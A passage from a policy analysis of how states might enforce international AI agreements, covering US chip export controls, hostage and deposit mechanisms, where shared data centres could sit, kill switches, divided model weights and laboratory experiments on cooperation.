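American allies are also looking for alternatives. At a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other European companies launched a coalition to reduce reliance on the United States and China. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026) reports that the two countries want the EU to give European suppliers a targeted preference, and that two companies are preparing a server with a French processor and a Dutch AI chip. The thirty projects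 presented in Paris are worth just over €3 billion in total, and many are unrelated to chips, so Europe will probably depend on American chips for years.

### Pax Silica promises no chips

Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains, is the nearest thing to an existing club. It began in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as partners, according to VOA. India became the tenth signatory in February 2026, as News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) reported. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

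On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. The declaration defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure behind AI and calls protecting them a shared endeavour. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not promise chips to any member. It sets no penalty for members that let technology leak and no terms for leaving.

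The declaration is mainly a starting point for more talks. Its signatories resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed on matters such as supply chains and security. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). A government that left would lose its place in those discussions and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. The declaration itself contains no exclusions, although China's foreign ministry responded by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings".

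### The rule on rented chips

The day after Singapore signed the declaration, the United States announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips there. The requirement was part of a rule published on 19 November by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

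When the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, they appeared to be free to rent the same chips elsewhere, and they did so for years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The only notable exception is for systems that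 rank or recommend content and products, such as those of online retailers.

The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem with goods made using ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that banning trade in such goods was not feasible. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is trying to control what chips produce by making suppliers check their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that a data centre raises a red flag if it cannot or will not provide enough information, and that the exporter must resolve the red flag before shipping anything.

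The rule excludes outsiders by where they have their headquarters. It does not offer a Chinese company better access in return for testing its models or obeying a limit on training, so it gives the company no reason to do either. It also burdens members of Pax Silica. Besides Singapore, the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rules on manufacturing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so those without separate approval face immediate disruption.

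American companies get better terms. They can receive chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil without the new country licence if their suppliers file monthly reports. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators. The suppliers' reports list the buyers, the final users and the quantity of chips, so the United States is using its position both to restrict access to chips and to monitor who has them. Farrell and Newman describe these as the two uses of a hub.

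The rule does make access partly conditional on how governments behave. BIS will consider how well each of the five countries enforces export controls and how closely it cooperates with American officials. The Commerce Department may also impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The pressure had some effect within two days. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reported that Singapore's prime minister had offered to facilitate American checks on companies there, and that Malaysia's trade minister had said data centre operators should comply.

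Complying with American chip rules could be expensive. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale quote the analyst Greg Poling, who thinks companies that want high-end American chips will have to give up Chinese customers altogether. Okun and Viterale also warn that China might retaliate. In May 2025, its commerce ministry said that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate Chinese law. A country that expects to lose Chinese trade by staying on good terms with Washington will value American chips less.

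A member will also value access to chips and computing power less if it cannot rely on the terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a plan that sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the top tier and limits on chips for some others, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The Trump administration never enforced the plan, and the November rule formally abolished it. The new rule may not last either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule, because the agency had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had also backed a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed.

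The United States allows exports of some advanced chips to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires the recipients to screen remote users. These conditions protect American supply and restrict what buyers may do with the chips, but they do not depend on whether China's government keeps any promise about AI.

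| Arrangement | What is conditional | Whom it binds or excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and its declaration | No specific benefit | Binds no member to an enforceable rule and excludes nobody |
| Limit on rented chips, November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies | Excludes those companies above the threshold unless BIS grants a licence; binds suppliers and operators everywhere |
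| Licences for five countries, November 2026 | Chips for buyers without an American parent company | Puts pressure on the five governments but promises them nothing |
| Sales to China, January 2026 | Some advanced chips | Binds sellers and buyers, but not China's government |

Singapore may be the first country to get something closer to an access club. On 17 November, its digital minister and the head of BIS agreed to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology. Singapore says it already knows how the advanced chips in its data centres are used, and American inspectors could check. If the United States promised a definite supply in return, and both sides agreed in advance what would end it, Singapore would have something specific to lose by breaking the rules, though the United States would still lose very little by breaking its promise.

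## Why does it matter whose territory the data centres are on?

The stronger country would have more reason to keep its promise if it had something valuable in its partner's territory, where the partner could seize it or switch it off. For AI, the obvious candidate is a data centre. But the host may be tempted to keep the data centre for itself, even if the stronger country honours the agreement.

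### What makes a good hostage

A hostage can be something other than a person. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost her nerve and wants to free her prisoner, but fears that he will go to the police. The prisoner can help by confessing to a crime of his own, or by committing one in front of her. She can then risk letting him go, because if he informs on her, she can inform on him.

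Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, works out when such a device succeeds. A party that would gain by abusing another's trust first hands over a hostage, something it loses only if it cheats. It will keep its word if the hostage is worth more to it than the extra gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a party whose partner complies gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying, so a hostage worth more than 2 is enough.

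Hostages also work between parties that will never deal with each other again. That matters for AI because a decisive breakthrough could leave the other side no later chance to retaliate. The hostage would still have to be worth more than the lead the cheater expects to gain, and the cheater must not be able to take it back by force once it has won.

A hostage is useless if the side that gave it can do without it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how John Marshall gave King Stephen of England his second son as a guarantee that he would keep an agreement, then brought in supplies and troops for a siege. When Stephen demanded surrender and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could have more sons. The arrangement also failed because Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

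The economist Oliver Williamson worried more that the holder would be tempted to keep the hostage. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he imagines a king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one to another court as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because her captor is less likely to want to keep her. A good hostage is therefore one that the giver values and the holder has little use for.

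Beth and Robert Yarbrough applied this reasoning to international trade in 1986. Firms often make investments that lose much of their value if a foreign market closes, and no world court reliably protects those investments. The Yarbroughs argued that when both sides have such investments at risk, the investments can act as economic hostages and help a trade agreement enforce itself.

Offering a hostage can also reveal a government's intentions. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job, which suggests that he does not expect to leave soon. A government that put its best computing cluster on a partner's soil would send a similar signal, because a government that planned to cheat would have more to lose by doing so.

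### A hostage that the holder can use

A data centre passes the first of Williamson's tests, because its owner would hate to lose it, but fails the second, because almost any government would like to have it.

This matters most when two countries exchange hostages. In the earlier example, a country gains 30 by cheating and loses only 20 by being expelled, so deterring it requires a further loss of at least 10. Suppose each country places data centres worth x on the other's territory, and each seizes what it hosts if the agreement breaks down. If a seized data centre is worth a fraction u of its original value to the host, a cheater loses x and gains ux, a net loss of x(1 − u).

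If the host can use everything it seizes, u is 1 and the net loss is zero, however much the two countries have exchanged. If half the value survives seizure, each country must place 20 units abroad to reach a net loss of 10. If a lock on the chips reduces the surviving value to a fifth, 12.5 units are enough. An exchange of data centres can therefore deter cheating only if something makes them much less useful after a seizure.

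A data centre abroad restrains the country that owns it rather than the country that hosts it. If Japan pays for a data centre in Texas, Japan has a reason to stay on good terms with the United States, which could seize the building. To restrain the United States, its partners would need machines that Americans own or depend on to be outside American territory.

A host government can also profit without seizing anything. Before a company digs a mine, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so the government offers it good terms. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the ownership. Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies.

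Suppose members spend 100 on a data centre abroad and could recover 40 by moving the chips elsewhere. The host could then demand concessions worth almost 60 before the members would be better off leaving. It might ask for higher taxes, more computing time or a change in an unrelated policy. It could also stop the chips at the border, which would leave the members with even less.

Unlike a mine, though, a data centre needs regular supplies from abroad. At the rate of wear assumed for the chip club, about half its chips would have worn out after three years, and the host would need someone to supply replacements. This gives the owners back some of their bargaining power, but it would help them little if the host expected a decisive breakthrough within months.

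### The plan to spread atomic plants

American officials faced a similar problem in 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and its main atomic plants were on its own territory. The State Department asked a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control the technology. Their answer was the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

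The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Governments and companies could run safer facilities, such as small research reactors. Any national attempt to mine uranium or build a separation plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess a government's motives.

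The Acheson-Lilienthal Report accepted that its proposed Atomic Development Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it. A UN guard could be "little more than a token". For protection, the Authority would instead spread its plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind.

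A seizure would also warn other countries. The consultants estimated that the country responsible would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep its stockpiles small and design its plants to be as hard as possible to use for weapons. The dangerous plants would be allocated among countries on security grounds. Each host could then choose a site within its borders to suit its own economy, and the Authority would supply it with the electricity.

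This plan depends on the other hosts also having plants they could seize. The plants are not hostages in Williamson's sense, because they would be very useful to the hosts holding them. If every host responded to a seizure by seizing its own plants, nobody would have a lasting advantage, but the world would have several new nuclear powers, and countries without plants would have nothing to seize.

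The weakest part of the plan was the transition. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that the existing plants would remain in the United States while the Authority established itself, so the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. This reassured Americans. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out to show where the United States would stand if another country double-crossed it. But the Soviet Union would have had to wait years for a balance, and the United States could have abandoned the plan before it was reached.

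Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal at the United Nations in June 1946, made this problem worse by insisting on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then stopped the process having given up little. Baruch also wanted violators to be punished swiftly, without Security Council members being able to veto the punishment.

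The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that international ownership would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. His own plan required countries to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months, when only the United States had any. The American proposal won ten votes in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

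The plan also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which the consultants thought would leave it able to run a reactor but unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not possible, and Baruch had doubts even then. If denaturing fails, a country can make weapons from fuel that inspectors had classed as safe, and its neighbours may get much less than a year's warning.

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan depended on cooperation between the two powers, so location could not have saved it from these disputes. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars of AI governance tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning, although some want to revive the idea of international control.

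Even a perfect balance of sites would give less warning with AI. A government that seized a data centre with no model in it would still need months to train one. If it found a finished model there and could unlock it, it could use the model the same day. Keeping the model weights out of the host's reach would then have to provide the year of delay that the consultants counted on.

### Four ways to place the machines

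Members of an AI project could put all its sites in the leading state, spread them among themselves, or use a neutral host. Two rivals could also host each other's sites. The table shows what would happen if the project had no special locks on its chips or models.

| Layout | Who can seize | Who can disable | What the others keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites in the leading state | The leading state | The leading state | Their engineers and a claim for compensation |
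| Sites spread among members | Each host, but only the sites on its own soil | Each host, by cutting the power at home | The sites in other countries |
| Rivals host each other's sites | Each rival can take what the other has placed there | Each rival, by cutting the power to the other's sites | The sites they host and whatever they kept at home |
| All sites in a neutral country | The neutral state, or a country that invades it | The neutral state | Nothing, unless they have backups elsewhere |

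The first layout is the cheapest to guard against spies, and it suits the leader. It also makes seizure very easy. An American government could order an operator in Virginia to stop serving foreign partners, without having to take the building by force. The value of those partners' shares in the project, however large, would then depend on American courts and politicians.

Spreading data centres across countries limits how much computing power any one host can seize. MacAskill's plan for Forethought puts half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the eight other founders divided their half equally, each would host just over 6% of the total. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, the others could match it only by pooling all their remaining computing power, quickly and without quarrelling.

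Splitting the project's compute evenly also does not give the countries equal compute overall. Suppose the project has 100 units of compute, half of it in the United States, and American companies have another 100 units outside the project, which they use to run existing models. After a seizure, the United States would have 150 units and its partners 50, plus whatever their own companies owned. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan avoided this problem by forbidding dangerous plants outside the Authority. MacAskill's draft restricts frontier training runs outside the project, but not the ownership of chips.

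Hosting each other's sites is the only one of the four layouts that gives the United States and China equal and direct leverage over each other. The United States could seize a Chinese cluster in Nevada, and China could seize an American one in Guizhou. As the earlier calculation shows, the threat of seizure deters nothing if each side can fully use what it seizes, so the sites would need locks to prevent that. Both governments would also worry about the other's spies at the sites. Neither would put its best machines there, but the machines only need to be valuable enough that their owner would not want to lose them.

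A neutral country with no AI industry would have less use for a seized cluster, which makes it a better holder in Williamson's terms. But it could rent the machines out or sell them to one side. It would also be the host most exposed to pressure, because it would be a small state housing the world's most valuable computers, which every large state wants. Members could deter it from seizing the site by threatening to restrict its trade or freeze its foreign assets, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves. They would first have to agree on a host, which would be politically contentious.

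### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's plan has two safeguards to stop the United States from taking over the data centres on its soil once they have produced AGI. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, if technically feasible, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. The draft treaty attached to the plan specifies how the sites would be divided but includes neither safeguard.

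A kill switch can work in two ways. The members can send the chips a stop signal, but a government planning a seizure would cut the cables first, so the signal would be most likely to fail when members needed it. Alternatively, the chips can be designed to stop unless they keep receiving permission, as with the renewable licences in some proposals for a chip club. Cutting the cables would then shut the data centre down once the current permission expired, but so would an ordinary network failure that lasted that long.

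Threshold secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, could protect the weights. The project would encrypt them with one key and give each of the nine founders a share of that key. Any six shares would reconstruct the key, but five would reveal nothing about it. The United States would therefore need five other founders to agree before it could decrypt the weights.

Six of the eight allies could also unlock the model without the United States, if they had a copy of the encrypted file. Under the draft treaty's voting rules, the United States can block the release of a model's weights, but the encryption would not enforce that veto. After a breakdown, the allies might hold a working copy of the model while the United States did not. This is a much stronger restraint on the United States than its partners' votes, and probably a reason for it to refuse the arrangement.

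Dividing the weights protects a model better in storage than in use. Chips have to hold the weights in memory, normally unencrypted, while the model is being trained or answering questions. A host with soldiers and engineers in the building could try to copy the weights from that memory.

The project could use chips that encrypt their memory and erase it if someone opens the case. It could also divide each model between sites in different countries so that no host had all of it, though constant traffic between the sites would slow the work. No one has shown that either method would work against a major power that controls the building. The 1946 plan similarly relied on a technical fix, denaturing, to make seized nuclear material harmless.

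### When does seizure stop paying?

The switch can deter seizure without being perfect. Suppose that the United States' 52% stake in the project is worth 52 to it. A successful seizure would be worth 80, which is the project's full value of 100 minus 20 for the harm from the partners' retaliation. If the switch works, the United States is left with disabled machines and angry allies, an outcome worth 20. If the switch works with probability p, the expected value of seizure is 20p + 80(1 − p), or 80 − 60p. Staying in the project is at least as good as seizing it when 80 − 60p is no more than 52, which requires p to be at least about 0.47.

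The required reliability depends heavily on what each outcome is worth.

| Situation | Successful seizure | Failed seizure | Switch must work with probability of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 20 | 0.47 |
| Partners cannot retaliate | 100 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Disabled machines are easy to repair | 80 | 40 | 0.70 |
| More of the project is abroad | 60 | 20 | 0.20 |

The last row shows that location and locks can substitute for each other. If the partners hold enough of the project to reduce the value of a successful seizure from 80 to 60, a switch that fails four times in five is still good enough. If they could reduce it below 52, they would not need a switch. Moving machines abroad may be easier than building a lock that nobody can break, at least until the project has a finished model that one site can run alone.

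This calculation depends on how reliable the potential seizer believes the switch to be. American engineers would help build the data centres and might secretly find a way round the switch. The American government would then know that the partners were not safe, while the partners still believed they were. Regular tests would help, but each test would stop some of the project's work and show the host how the switch operates.

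A switch is also a poor answer to small breaches. Suppose the United States used a little more computing time than its share. Shutting everything down would destroy the allies' own 15% of the project, worth 15, so the United States could safely assume that they would complain instead. But after a full seizure, the allies would have almost nothing left to lose, so their threat to use the switch would be believable.

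### False alarms and sabotage

The more people who can stop the project, the more likely it is to stop for a bad reason. A kill switch could go off because of a software error or a false report of a seizure. A hacker might steal one member's codes, and a new government might use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

Suppose each of the nine founders has a 5% chance of sending a wrongful shutdown signal in a given year. Suppose also that if the United States seized the data centres, each of the other eight would have a 30% chance of getting a genuine signal through. The project could shut down after one signal or wait for two or three.

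| Signals needed | Chance of stopping a seizure | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 37% |
| Two | 74% | 7% |
| Three | 45% | 0.8% |

Requiring two signals looks best here. It prevents most wrongful shutdowns and keeps the switch well above the 47% it needs, while requiring three puts it just below. The table treats wrongful signals in the same year as simultaneous, which overstates the risk in the last two rows. It also assumes that the signals succeed or fail independently. If the host can block all eight by cutting one cable, giving more members switches adds little protection.

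False alarms would weaken the leader's reasons to stay in the project. If a single signal were enough to trigger a shutdown, and each shutdown reduced the project's value by a tenth, members could expect to lose about 15% over four years. In the earlier example, a 14% loss from delays was enough to make the United States leave even when a breakthrough was far off. Requiring two signals would reduce the expected loss to about 3%.

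A multi-sovereign project would give up this compromise and let any member halt the whole project alone, so no country, however small, would have to trust a majority. With nine members, it would resemble the first row of the table, and each new member would be another possible source of error or blackmail. New Zealand, for example, could demand a larger share of the profits in return for not stopping a trillion-dollar training run. This design may suit two or three members of similar strength, each of which could seriously harm the others anyway. The United States seems much less likely to give eight allies this power.

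An outsider could exploit the switches too. A country that feared the project could bribe an official with access to the codes instead of bombing the data centres. Temporary shutdowns are safer than switches that destroy the chips, because the members can reverse a mistake. But a host that has seized the building may also be able to reverse a temporary shutdown (see the third row of the seizure table).

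### The Abu Dhabi campus

The best-known recent case of placing data centres on both sides is a deal between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of the computing power. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

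In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to tighten its rules against the diversion of American technology. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the United States had approved some of the chip exports after the UAE made plans to match the investment dollar for dollar.

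Each country would therefore have assets on the other's soil, which gives the UAE a good reason to leave the campus alone. If the UAE seized the American machines in Abu Dhabi, the United States could stop sending chips and freeze Emirati investments in American data centres that are at least as large. The UAE would gain little or no computing power, and its equipment would soon be ageing.

Although the deal is formally reciprocal, its penalties fall mainly on the UAE, the weaker partner, so the data centres do less to restrain the United States. If the United States broke the deal and took over the Emirati-financed sites, it would gain at least as much capacity as it lost in Abu Dhabi, because the UAE has promised to match the campus in full. American companies with machines in Abu Dhabi would suffer and would lobby against a breach. But most of the United States' computing power would still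 be at home, and the UAE would still need American chips.

The promises also cover investment and chip security. The announced terms do not limit frontier training or create joint control over a model. The deal shows that governments will place expensive AI infrastructure on each other's territory when both expect to profit, even though neither could fully protect its property there. It does not yet show whether such placements would keep a government to a promise it wanted to break.

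### Attacks on sites abroad

A data centre that serves as a hostage can also be damaged by someone outside the agreement. Amazon reported that drones struck two of its data centres in the UAE in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. These were ordinary commercial sites, separate from the planned campus. The damage disrupted cloud services in the region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

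Raub's extended model allows for such bad luck, where something goes wrong even though everyone has kept their word. This risk makes a hostage less effective. If war has a one-in-four chance of destroying each hosted site whatever the owner does, the owner has, on average, only three-quarters of the site's value left to lose by cheating. In the earlier exchange with locked chips, each country would then have to place about 16.7 units abroad, instead of 12.5, to make cheating unprofitable.

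Spreading sites over several countries limits the damage from any one attack, but it also gives the project more borders to defend and draws it into each host's quarrels. A Gulf state may see an advantage in this, because American machines on its soil give the United States another reason to defend it, though the United States may see that as a drawback.

After a seizure, the other members might consider attacking the site. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, could deter any state from seeking sole control of advanced AI.

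Enforcing a joint project by threatening to destroy seized data centres favours militarily powerful countries. The United States could plausibly make this threat if a small host country seized a site, but the Netherlands could not if the United States seized one in Virginia. China could, but it would risk nuclear war. A switch that turns the machines off from abroad is useful to an American ally because it doesn't require an attack on American soil.

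## What do experiments with deposits and simulated AI races show?

Researchers cannot run trials with great powers' data centres, so they have tested hostages, deposits and linked agreements in games that volunteers play for money, and have simulated AI races on computers. These mechanisms often worked, but mostly when an experimenter held the money and enforced the rules.

### Will people hand over a hostage?

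In theory, a party keeps its word if it would forfeit a deposit, or "hostage", worth more than it could gain by cheating. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) tested this in several prisoner's dilemma experiments. *Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) tested further scenarios. Raub's later survey of the evidence reports that hostages have a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they compensate the injured party.

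That finding complicates Williamson's advice to choose a hostage that the holder has little use for, because only a useful hostage compensates the holder if the owner cheats. Raub's model leaves out the holder's temptation to seize the hostage, because the holder can claim it only if the owner cheats or bad luck ruins the deal. He lists this danger among the questions for further research.

People may also refuse to post a hostage that would benefit them. In one experiment, 216 people played prisoner's dilemmas in which they could first post hostages. Both players reliably posted hostages and cooperated when posting was the cautious choice, meaning the one with the least bad worst outcome. An equilibrium of posting and cooperating, in which neither player could gain by changing plans alone, was not enough by itself. Fees discouraged people from posting, and bonuses attached to the hostage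 made no difference.

A data centre on a rival's territory fails this test of caution, because its owner could lose it without having done anything wrong. Two governments might therefore refuse an exchange that would leave both better off. Locks on the chips would reduce what the host gains by seizing them, but the owner would still lose its machines.

### A deposit with a neutral holder

A neutral third party could hold the hostage instead. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, designed a scheme of this kind, which other researchers later tested. It applies to public goods, such as clean air, which benefit everyone whoever pays for them. A safe pace of AI development has some of the same features. The scheme has four steps:

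1. Each country decides whether to pay a deposit to the neutral body.
2. If any country refuses, the others get their deposits back and nobody is bound.
3. If all pay, each country decides whether to contribute its agreed share.
4. Countries that contribute get their deposits back, and the others forfeit theirs.

Suppose that each unit a country contributes costs it *a* and brings it a smaller benefit, *b*. Withholding its share of *c* units saves the country (*a* − *b*)*c*, so it will contribute if its deposit is larger than this amount, whatever the others do.

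For example, suppose five countries have 20 units each and agree to contribute 10. Each unit contributed gives every country 0.4 units, including the contributor. If all five contribute, each spends 10 and receives 20. If one country contributes nothing, it saves 10 and loses 4 in benefits, so it gains 6. Forfeiting a deposit of more than 6 would outweigh that gain.

Paying the deposit is fairly safe, because everyone who paid gets a refund if any country refuses, and if all pay, the others have the same reason to contribute. But a country that expects others to refuse gains nothing by paying, so the scheme can still fail if every country expects this. Even a small handling fee makes the problem worse, because a country with that expectation would then lose money by paying.

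Each country must also be able to afford its deposit and its contribution at the same time. In the example, a country with 20 units could promise to contribute at most 12.5, because it would need the other 7.5 for its deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest working towards larger goals in annual or monthly steps and reusing the deposits. This resembles a series of short, renewable pauses in AI training. Short steps work less well if a single breach could bring a decisive lead, because shortening the step would not reduce that gain.

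*Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) argues that a penalty must deter cheating and that members must be willing to impose it. A deposit makes the penalty easier to impose, because the cheater has already paid, but imperfect monitoring makes cheating harder to deter. If the neutral body had only a 32% chance of discovering a breach, as in Gan's example, the deposit would have to exceed 18.75 units to deter a gain of 6 units. A country that had spent 10 of its 20 units on its contribution could not afford that.

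Gerber and Wichardt would make each country prove that it had contributed before it got its deposit back. A country could prove fairly easily that it had closed a power station, but it would find it much harder to prove that it had not trained a model in secret.

### Must everyone pay?

In laboratory experiments, Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, found that groups using deposits achieved nearly all the possible gains when the agreement required everyone to join. When it required only some of them to join, deposits were far less effective and sometimes disruptive.

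Other experiments support this. McEvoy (2008) let members of a coalition break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement. Contributions fell, partly because many members cheated and partly because a stable coalition now needed more members. Contributions rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everyone joined. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm) found that groups often came close to the best possible result when every player had to take part in negotiations over the lowest common denominator.

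If an agreement takes effect only when every country joins, no country can stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint. But this rule also gives each country a veto. That would change little in a pact between the United States and China, since either could already prevent one by refusing to sign, but it would let one small country block a worldwide halt to frontier training.

Players in larger groups may also be less certain what the others will do, and so cooperate less. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) varied the number of players in a repeated dilemma while keeping constant how patient they had to be for cooperation to benefit them. Players still cooperated less in larger groups, which Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute to this uncertainty.

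A deposit seems to reduce that uncertainty, regardless of how much it reduces the gain from cheating. In a second experiment, reported in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), Cherry and McEvoy found that deposits remained highly effective when players were unsure how much they would benefit from cooperating. Their results also suggest that deposits too small to deter cheating can still help players coordinate. This is encouraging for agreements that most members want to succeed. But a government that expected a secret training run to put it permanently ahead would probably be willing to forfeit a small deposit.

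In the laboratory, the experimenter holds the deposits and has no reason to keep them or favour one player. Gerber and Wichardt suggest that the World Bank could hold deposits for countries, but the United States is its largest shareholder, so China might doubt that it would ever withhold an American deposit. Even so, a deposit holder has an easier job than a court, because it only has to refuse a refund rather than collect a fine from a country that has already cheated.

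### When cheating costs access to trade

A club that controls chips would threaten its members with losing access to chips instead of losing a deposit. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested a similar threat with 600 students at two German universities. Each student played 25 rounds in the same anonymous group of five.

In each round, a player handed in either a red card, which helped the whole group, or a black card, which saved the player 3 tokens. In the unlinked game, everyone also received the full gains from trade, whichever card they played. In the linked game, players who chose different colours lost their gains from trading with each other. The instructions described only cards and payoffs, without mentioning trade or public goods.

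All groups played the unlinked game for the first five rounds. They then voted four times on whether to link the games, and played five rounds after each vote. In some groups, one vote was enough to link the games, and players could still choose either card. In others, linking needed a large majority, and those who voted for it had to play red for the next five rounds. Barrett and Dannenberg made the majority just large enough that everyone else would do better by playing red too. That was three players when the gains from trade were large (up to 12 tokens a round) and four when they were small (up to 4).

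| Gains from trade | Votes needed to link | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Red cards in linked groups, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | One | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Large | Three, who must play red | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Small | One | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Small | Four, who must play red | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Players handed in red cards 40–46% of the time in the first five rounds, before any group could link the games. By the last five rounds, the rate had fallen to 17–36% in groups whose games remained unlinked.

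When one vote was enough to link, groups tried linking early but often failed to settle on red. After 15 of the 18 failures, the group either failed again or gave up on linking. When linking needed a large majority, groups took longer to try it, but it nearly always worked.

Most of that success came from the rule that bound the voters. Barrett and Dannenberg ran other groups with the same majorities but let everyone play either card after the vote, and these groups did no better than those in which a single vote was enough. The later version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. Software enforced the commitment in the laboratory, but no court or police force could enforce a pact between great powers. The one-vote groups are therefore a better guide to self-enforcing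 agreements. Their results suggest that the threat of losing access works well if the access is valuable and unreliably if it is not.

The threat of losing trade is also stronger in the experiment than it would be between two countries, because a player who defected could lose trade with four others. In the same game with only two players, playing a black card would still save 3 tokens. If the gains from trade were small, the player would lose only 1 token of trade, so the threat would fail. If they were large, the player would lose 3 tokens and be indifferent between the two choices.

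The students earned about €11 to €21 on average, depending on the version of the game. Games with stakes of this size can show whether people understand a threat and can coordinate around it, but they show little about what a government would risk for a decisive lead in AI, or how it would handle pressure from its generals, companies and voters.

### Rewards and penalties in a simulated race

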